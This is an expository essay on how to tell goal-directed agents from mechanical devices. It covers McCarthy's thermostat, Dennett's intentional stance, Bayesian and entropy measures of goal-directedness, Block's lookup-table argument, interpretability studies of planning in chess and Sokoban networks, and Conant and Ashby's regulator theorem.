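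McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not credit it with beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit even here, because thermostats measure temperature in many different ways and "it believes the room is too cold" describes a state they all share.

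McCarthy's own house gave him a better example. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken, but a valve had stuck, so the system could not shut off the hot water, and it could not detect this. Talking about beliefs helped him separate two kinds of fault, a wrong reading and a right reading that the system could not act on. A plumber could have made the same distinction without mentioning beliefs, but when many people have altered a large computer program over the years, there may be nobody who knows its details well enough to do so. McCarthy gives the example of such a program failing to run a user's job, where someone diagnoses the problem by asking whether the program believes that the job has just run or that the user's quota has run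 out.

McCarthy set limits on when an observer may ascribe beliefs to a system. His criteria include that the beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain the system's behaviour as a way of achieving the goals ascribed to it. The observer should also ascribe no more beliefs than are needed to explain the behaviour, and so none to a stone. Complexity is not the test, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but much harder to credit with beliefs.

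In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett denies that a thermostat has beliefs. His unity condition rules them out because one mechanism already explains everything the beliefs would explain. His disagreement with McCarthy and Dennett is smaller than it looks, because they agree that the mechanical explanation of a thermostat is about as simple as the mental one. Unlike Bennett, they think this is enough to justify attributing beliefs to it.

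### Weighing an agent against a device

If the distinction depends on which description is simpler or predicts better, we should be able to calculate which side a system falls on. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to do this. It describes a device by an input-output map, which gives the device's response, or the probability of each response, to whatever it has sensed, and an agent by the goal it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so the calculation compares how well each kind of description accounts for what the system did.

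It uses Bayes' rule, the rule for updating the odds between two hypotheses in light of evidence. If both start equally likely, the final odds are the probability of the observed behaviour under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a system takes ten steps, with four possible actions at each step. It might be pursuing any of four goals. At every step, it takes the single best action for the same one of these goals.

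Under the agent hypothesis, the system makes mistakes some fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. The observer doesn't know ε beforehand, so they average over every value from 0 to 1. The chance of ten best actions in a row is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages to 1/11. The observer also had a one in four chance of guessing the goal, so the probability of this behaviour under the agent hypothesis is at least 1/44. It could be higher, because another goal may call for some of the same actions.

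On the device hypothesis, the system has a fixed tendency to take each action in each situation, and the observer has to learn these tendencies from scratch. The first time a situation comes up, each action has a probability of 1/4. If the same situation keeps recurring and the system always responds in the same way, the probability of that response rises to 2/5 the second time, 3/6 the third and so on, up to 10/13 the tenth time. The probability of all ten responses is the product of these fractions, 1/286. If all ten situations differ, earlier responses don't help the observer predict later ones, and the probability is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

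| Different situations in the ten steps | Probability on the device hypothesis | Odds in favour of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, met ten times | 1/286 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 2, each met five times | 1/3,136 | 71 to 1 |
| 5, each met twice | 1/100,000 | about 2,300 to 1 |
| 10, each met once | 1/1,048,576 | about 23,800 to 1 |

The agent hypothesis gives 1/44 in every row, because the goal predicts the right action in a new situation as easily as in an old one. A system whose varied responses all serve one goal therefore looks like an agent. This is close to Bennett's idea, but quantified.

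The top row is suspicious, though. A stone that falls ten squares straight down a grid meets the same situation at every step and always makes the same move. If the ground is one of the four possible goals, the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favor of the stone being an agent. If it falls a hundred squares, they rise to about 440 to 1. This happens because this version of the device hypothesis doesn't give simple rules such as "always go down" a higher prior probability, while the agent hypothesis includes the map and the calculation of the best route without a penalty for the added complexity.

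Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that would treat the stone better. It gives each possible device a starting probability that depends on the length of the shortest program for it, so simple rules start with much higher probabilities. But one of the possible programs is a planner with a goal written into it. The device hypothesis can therefore copy any agent with a fixed penalty for including the planner, and the agent hypothesis can never lead by more than that penalty. The researchers suggest also counting the time that a program takes to run, which increases the penalty for copying an agent.

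They expect the thermostat to be a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Another of their examples is a network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the position on the board and can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. On this view, a system can be a clear case of an agent without comparing courses of action, although the problem-solving view requires that comparison.

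### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons are the possible goals. A device can respond only to its last move and to whatever is in the square ahead. The table converts the paper's results into odds.

| What the triangle does | Better description |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device, more than 200 million to 1 |
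| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | agent, nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device, by a huge margin |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device, about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon scores higher than the perfect route to the magenta one because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach. A system that was not pursuing the blue balloon would have been very unlikely to get there. An agent can therefore be quite bad at pursuing its goal and still be easy to recognise.

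The triangle that turns at walls behaves rather like the torpedo with the wall-following rule, and a short rule also covers everything the triangle does. The paper notes that one might say the triangle wants to avoid walls. The agent hypothesis could not include that explanation, because avoiding walls was not among the four available goals. If it had been, the device hypothesis could probably still have won, but by less.

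The choice of hypotheses matters even more in another run, in which the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. The calculation strongly favors the device description if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but for the same path it favors the agent description by an even larger margin if an agent may occasionally switch goals, as people do.

Another limitation is that the calculation allows only agents and devices, so it has to rate one of them as more likely even when both predict poorly. For the random path, both predict worse than giving each move a probability of 1/4. An experimenter can also dictate every move in the simulator, so the triangle may have circled without containing a circling mechanism. The paper accepts that its verdicts are about paths, and calls the result a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer already knows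 and assumes.

### How well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random, and they leave out the comparison with a mechanical description.

Their main example is a mouse like the one on the icy squares, except that it can see which side the cheese is on and never slips. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

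1. Imagine a whole family of cheese-seekers, from hopeless to perfect. Each is as random as it can be while still getting the cheese as often as it does.
2. Find the member of the family that best predicts the mouse. Here it is the one that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this member gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the figure for someone tossing a coin.

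With natural logarithms, the cheese-seeker's figure is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin's is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The bottom row is correct, because a mouse that always runs away from cheese is as easy to predict from the cheese's position as one that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can give such a mouse a negative score. The highest possible score grows with the number of options at each decision. It also grows with the number of decisions, because a long run of good choices is stronger evidence of a goal than a single one. Ten perfect choices among four actions would score ten times ln 4, or 13.9. The score is always zero for a goal the system cannot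 affect.

They also tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge. The system starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, while wind sometimes blows it an extra square toward the cliff. As they made the system's moves more random, its score fell toward zero, as it should.

In their other, more revealing experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and looked at systems that pursued it perfectly. The score for the enlarged goal fell because success was easier, which made it weaker evidence that the system was trying. They then had the computer search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The systems always went to the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those squares better than the broader goal the experimenters had set.

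FIDO would score high on this measure in open water, where an observer could predict almost every turn by assuming that it was trying to reach the noise. At the wall, its score for reaching the submarine would fall sharply, while its score for keeping the two hydrophones' signals equal would stay high. So the measure can distinguish the torpedo from the planner only if someone tests both goals with a wall in the way.

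MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The score can change a great deal with the variables the observer picks and how finely the observer divides them. Every system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, and the remedy is similar: the observer should choose goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. A system may also have a goal that nobody thought to measure, so a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

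### The missing cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of variables. Their first example is a mouse wandering through a grid that contains no cheese, though the mouse may be looking for some. Every route is equally good, so they argue that random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese, and that the measure counts any system as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

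This seems wrong as a criticism of the measure, because it gives the mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score possible in an empty grid, so a zero does not show that the mouse has no such goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about low scores in general.

The example brings back the problem of the man who gropes in the dark for matches that are not there. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that searches every corner once and a mouse that wanders aimlessly both score zero for getting cheese, though only the first seems to be looking for it. An observer could tell them apart by watching them in many grids, some with hidden cheese and some without, because the searching mouse would find it more often. The score would then measure how the mouse does across the whole collection of grids, which somebody has to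 choose.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse wants. It may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it might lose interest if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat. Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or the same goal with one more condition. The simulated grid with the enlarged goal illustrates the problem, since the broad and narrow goals led to the same route.

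Experiments can settle some of these questions. Someone could swap the cheese for another kind, or for bread, and see whether the mouse still comes. But each experiment settles only one question, and some conditions will always remain untested. Scientists face this problem with every generalisation, not just with those about goals. It also casts more doubt on which goal the mouse has than on whether it has one, because "this cheese", "any cheese" and "food" all predict the mouse's behaviour much better than a coin toss does.

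Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that the task leaves no common trace, though they acknowledge that the program may have been the wrong kind to find one. We can also infer little about planners from this result, because the planner at the wall has its target marked on a map, and a programmer who knew the program could point to that mark.

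Two mice competing for the same cheese pose a harder practical problem. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard think a later method, which its developers applied to language models, might avoid some of the simpler problems by first measuring what a system can do.

They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A score shows how well a system fits the model used to describe it, and a different model could give a different score. They still accept the use of such measures, but want researchers to state their assumptions explicitly and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

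### Patterns in the noise

Dennett had answered a similar charge long before. He agrees that an observer has to take up the intentional stance to see beliefs and goals, but he insists that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. To make the point, he borrows Martians from the philosopher Robert Nozick. They know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would still miss something, because the stockbroker could have placed the order with countless other movements and the market would have responded the same way.

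Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a test for whether a pattern is real. In a grid of 900 dots, each black or white, listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the dots form black and white stripes with a few errors, describing the stripes and then listing the errors takes far fewer bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

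The mouse passes this test, and its score shows by how much. Suppose it makes 900 choices and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that each move was left or right needs 900 bits to record the moves. Someone who also knows where the cheese was each time, and treats the mouse as a fairly reliable cheese-seeker, needs about 650. The saving of 0.28 bits per move is the score of 0.19 in different units. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this number describes a relation between the mouse and a model, but like the fit between a key and a lock, that relation doesn't depend on who is looking.

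Dennett leaves more to the observer than this might suggest, because the same dots can contain more than one real pattern. In his example, Brown and Jones each have their own account of what Ella believes and wants, and both predict her behaviour well for years. They then disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks that there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs, and that the observer can then choose between the two descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept almost all of this, but they could not accept that the number of bits each description saves is an objective fact about Ella.

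Even the marble in its bowl has a goal description shorter than the full list, since "it wants to be at the bottom" predicts the marble far better than chance. To exclude the marble, an observer has to compare the goal with the best mechanical description, as Orseau and colleagues do, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since based a criterion for real patterns on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. A thermostat's mechanism and goal each take about a sentence to describe, so the choice of language could easily determine which description is shorter. For a strong chess program, a list of its replies to every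 position would be so much longer than a statement of its goal and the rules of chess that no reasonable choice of language could reverse the result.

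## Can stored responses be enough?

A lookup table is a policy stored as a list of situations with a response beside each. A table covering every chess position would be enormously long but easy to use. A machine that found the current position in the table and played the move beside it would play as well as the program that supplied the moves. It would do so without comparing moves or predicting their results, and the main views disagree about whether it would be intelligent.

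### Every reply written down in advance

The philosopher Ned Block applied this idea to conversation in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. John McCarthy had mentioned such a program in passing in 1956, but Block built a full argument on it. He was arguing against a definition based on a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first improved the definition by removing the judge, who might be gullible. In his version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity.

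The programmers of Block's machine start by listing everything a judge could type first. Beside each remark they write one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Below each reply they list everything the judge could type next, with one reply to each, and they continue until the lists cover an hour of typing. The lists are finite because a person can type only so many characters in an hour. During the test, the machine finds the judge's remark, prints the reply beside it and moves to the list below that reply.

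Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, his later textbook chapter, compares it to a jukebox. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation although only one was intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent would then depend partly on what goes on inside the system. Block thought stored responses could also produce all of a robot's behaviour, provided its senses could deliver only a finite number of different signals, as a camera does when it turns a scene into dots.

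Block's argument relies only on the claim that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. He did not claim that an intelligent system must work the way people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### The size of the table

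Block started with an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

The branching version of the machine needs fewer entries because the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's remarks multiply the number of possible conversations. With 10¹⁵ possible remarks at each turn, the number of replies grows as follows.

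| Remarks the judge makes | Replies in the table, roughly | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | one person writing a reply every second would need 32 million years |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | a million billion tables of the first size |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Even these figures are too low, because a judge may also type nonsense, which the machine must answer sensibly. Block suggested restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. If that left the judge only a million possible remarks at each turn, an hour's conversation would still need 10³⁰⁰ replies.

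So nobody will ever build the machine, and many people think this answers Block. He replied that a definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. A married bachelor is impossible in any universe, whatever its physics. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible in the same way.

This is a good answer to someone offering a definition, but it doesn't address someone who claims only that, in our universe, anything that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing more than looking up replies. The table of sizes supports that claim very strongly. A judge who is still getting sensible answers after six remarks can rule out a pure lookup table, but not a trick that needs less storage.

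Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids the exponential explosion that Newell and Simon described. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside, and he seems right. He also posed a dilemma. If a system need only postpone the explosion until the test is over, his machine or a cleverer variant might qualify, and if it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not. The first half is weak, since a pure lookup table can't postpone the explosion past the sixth remark, and a variant that can is no longer a pure lookup table.

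### Who thought of the joke

Another reply, which Block accepted, is that the conversation does show intelligence, but the programmers' rather than the machine's. If the machine makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun as an answer to the remark that prompted it. Block compared the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The player's brilliant-looking games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

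Block argued that machines could be intelligent even though people design them all. A machine with general methods for learning or solving problems could produce replies that nobody had thought of, and those replies would be its own. By this standard, the General Problem Solver's solution to the Tower of Hanoi was partly its own.

But the programmers can't be the whole explanation. Block added in a note that if the table had come together by a cosmic accident, there would be no programmers to credit and the machine would be just as unintelligent. He thought the machine lacked intelligence because its processing is so elementary. He admitted he could say little about what richer processing would involve, except that it might have to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning. His argument therefore establishes one clear case of an unintelligent system but doesn't settle where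 intelligence begins.

The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If so, what the machine says should differ in some way from what an intelligent speaker would say. For example, a table completed last year has no reply about this morning's events. Block had anticipated this example and pointed out that someone just back from 25 years on a desert island would do no better, so ignorance of recent events does not show a lack of intelligence.

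### Compression

The third reply is more useful for thinking about real systems. Since a full table won't fit in the universe, any working system has to store something shorter and work out its responses from that. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ rows. A child can replace it with the sums of single digits, which take 100 rows, and a rule for carrying. But the answer is no longer stored, so the child has to compute it one column at a time.

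This shows that a practical system computes, but not that it is intelligent, because simple tricks can compress a table of responses. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, looks for words such as "father" in what a person types and responds with a stock question about them. One version is 200 lines long. Block was a referee at a public contest in 1991 in which five of ten judges took a descendant of ELIZA for a human. Most of the judges, however, knew little about computers and didn't know how to ask a tricky question. Block thought a machine with a small table and a few such tricks might do as well as many bored or distracted people.

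Block also imagined a computer that tracks every particle in someone's body and calculates which keys the person's fingers will press. This computer avoids the exponential explosion because it can keep solving the same equations throughout the conversation. He thought it was arguably unintelligent too, but admitted that his case was incomplete. This example is much less convincing than the table. If the person weighs two replies before choosing one, something in the simulation corresponds to each reply and to the weighing, but nothing in the table does.

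### Which views the table threatens

The argument does not weaken the problem-solving view, because the machine compares nothing before it replies. The programmers may have compared several replies when they wrote the table, but the machine stores only the results. But those who hold this view have to accept that behaviour alone can never prove that a system is solving problems.

Stored responses are a bigger problem for views that judge intelligence by behaviour. Under the 1943 classification, which ignored inner workings, the table would belong in the same class as Aunt Bertha. The table also has a larger repertoire than any person, so anyone who measures intelligence by the number of responses has to add a condition about where the responses come from.

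Among the views about representation, Sterelny's and Dretske's can both exclude the machine, because each of its entries has one use and it learned none of them. Bennett's unity condition has more trouble excluding it. The table is a vast collection of separate links between remarks and replies, which all serve one goal and occur together because of the programmers. To exclude the machine, Bennett would need one of the further requirements that he said intelligence involves.

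A fixed table could also appear to pass the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, which is whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. Each entry in Block's table depends on the whole history so far. A robot with such a table would have one set of entries for what to do after slipping on the ice many times and another for what to do after not slipping, so from outside it would appear to learn even though the table never changed.

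The machine is a bigger problem for Dennett's view than for the others. An observer could predict its behavior by asking what Aunt Bertha would believe and want. If the intentional stance is all that matters, then the machine has beliefs, and the agent-or-device calculation would classify it as an agent. Dennett's amendment about explosion avoids this result, but it makes the inside of the system matter. He could instead accept that the machine has beliefs, on the ground that nobody will ever meet one, though few people would be comfortable with that.

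### A chess network trained to imitate a search program

Since 2024, researchers have been able to test some of these ideas on trained neural networks. Once training ends, a network is a fixed collection of numbers. A chess network takes in a position, does a fixed amount of arithmetic in a series of layers, and outputs a move. From the outside, it could be a compressed lookup table.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well such a network could play. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters, or adjustable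 numbers, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, with no search program attached.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It found every move of the solution in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. The rating against people slightly overstates the network's ability. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish's choice, because the network tended to switch between ways of winning without finishing the game.

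Memory can't explain these results. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, and nearly every full game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network was also too small to store the estimates it was trained on. Each estimate fell into one of 128 bands, which takes 7 bits to record, so a plain list of them would take about 107 billion bits. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the network had room for about a twelfth of that, so it had to find patterns that held across many positions.

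The program compares every legal move by its predicted result, which satisfies a literal reading of the problem-solving view. But a table of Stockfish's estimates would allow the same comparison, so the important question is how the network gets its numbers. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that it had learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based method, but their results are equally compatible with a huge collection of rules of thumb, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell these explanations apart.

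### Looking ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program. The researchers removed the search and studied only the part that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

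The researchers wanted chess positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela found the knight move by looking ahead, part of its internal computation should concern h4, a square that no piece will reach until the third move.

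The first test damaged the information on one square at a time. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for a single square, in a single layer, from the altered version into the original. In the tenth layer, doing this to the destination of the third move lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most sensitive of the other squares gave an equivalent fall from 50 per cent to about 37.

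The second test concerned how information travels between squares. One component in a late layer often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The researchers set the single number controlling that link to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut the probability Leela gave the correct move from 50 per cent to 18 or lower, and it typically did more damage than removing all 4,095 of that component's other links. Finally, they trained a very simple program to read the third move from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent using numbers from an untrained copy of the network.

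So a system that seems only to map positions to moves can work out some future moves before choosing one. The AlphaGo network that Orseau and colleagues used as an example of strong play without looking ahead may do the same. The lack of an attached search program doesn't show that a network uses only the present position.

A system can look ahead without comparing courses of action, however. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compared it with others. They also chose puzzles that favoured their hypothesis, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Training on the results of an earlier version's searches may also have helped Leela. In that respect it resembles the table, whose makers compared the options beforehand, except that Leela learned to do some of the looking ahead itself in positions it had never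 met.

Later studies filled part of the gap. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, although this varies greatly between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler components and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent. Where the network strongly favoured one move, removing a component changed later components for the same move by 67 per cent on average, but those for the rival move by only 2 per cent. The network seems to assess candidate moves side by side and then choose one, which is close to what the problem-solving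 view requires. Part of this separation may come from the network's design, which calculates each move's final score from the two squares the move connects.

The number of layers limits how many steps such a network can carry out in sequence. The theoretical paper *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network with *k* layers that can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead when searching a web of connected points. Five layers give 5 steps, six give 9 and seven give 17. The paper also proves that training on suitable worked examples can produce this network. Nobody has shown that Leela uses this method, but the formula shows how a modest number of layers could be enough to look quite far ahead.

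### Solutions that the network discards

Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, a move that any program searching even one move ahead would find. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers removed a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 per cent.

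Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The 2024 tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was working but a later part of the network changed the answer.

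The likely cause is a preference for safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the caution was sometimes useful.

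Judging a system by its output can also lead to the opposite mistake from the one with Block's machine, whose table gives good answers without solving anything. In these puzzles, Leela sometimes solves the problem and then plays a bad move, and an observer who saw only the move would conclude that Leela couldn't solve it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Unlike Leela, the network studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did not learn from searches. It learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the puzzle impossible. The network had no search program or built-in simulator of the game. It had an internal state that lasted from one move to the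 next, and it updated this state three times before each move.

The researchers guessed that a plan would record, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained simple programs to predict these two directions from the network's numbers for that square. The programs did far better than similar ones given only the board. Across the grid, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often several moves before the player acted on them.

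The plan read from the network might be a by-product that the network never uses, so the researchers tried rewriting it. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short way. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table compares the percentage of levels that the network then solved the long way with the percentage when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

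| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, its internal plan came to match its later actions more closely, and it solved more levels. During training, the player began to benefit from pausing as it began to form plans.

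Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses them to guide its actions. Their measurements give good evidence that the network forms plans and that these plans guide its actions. Their evidence that it evaluates plans consists mostly of examples, such as a level in which the network first plans an obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

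*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could do the evaluating. The researchers studied a separately trained network of the same design and found that particular sets of its numbers represent moves such as "a box will go right from here". Learned rules extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers stopped 59 of these sets from carrying information over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 sets that don't hold the plan reduced it by 10.5 per cent. They found the same kind of rules in four more networks.

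The planner at the wall in the first section worked in much the same way, except that a programmer wrote its method, while training produced the network's. Training stored a way of building routes, not the routes themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this most clearly by moving their network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to a 40-by-40 level. The network solved it after they strengthened its route-extending rules by a factor of 1.4 so that longer routes would hold together. A lookup table for the small boards would have had no entry for any position on the large one.

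## Does a large repertoire require a model of the world?

The Sokoban network could handle a board far larger than those it trained on because it had learned something general about how boxes and walls work. This looks like a world model, which is information inside a system that would allow someone to predict the results of its possible actions. Brooks's robots suggest that a system can have a wide range of successful responses without a world model, but a few robots can't establish what is necessary in general. Several researchers have tried to settle the question by mathematical proof.

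### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known attempt to show that a regulator needs a model is Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought they had shown that anyone designing a regulator must build a model of the system it regulates. They also applied the result to the brain, which they said must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

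Their set-up resembles Ashby's heater example, with the night's cold as the state of the system, the heater's setting as the regulator's response and the room's temperature as the outcome. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means they are as predictable as possible.

Suppose that when the room loses 4 degrees, the controller sometimes leaves the heater off and sometimes adds 4 degrees, so the room ends up at 16 on some of these nights and 20 on others. One of these temperatures is at least as common as the other over all nights, and the controller could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the setting that leads to it. An optimal regulator therefore never lets one state lead to two different outcomes. If two settings gave the same temperature, the controller could choose between them at random without making the outcomes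 less predictable, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity, so their regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. They call it a model of the system because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

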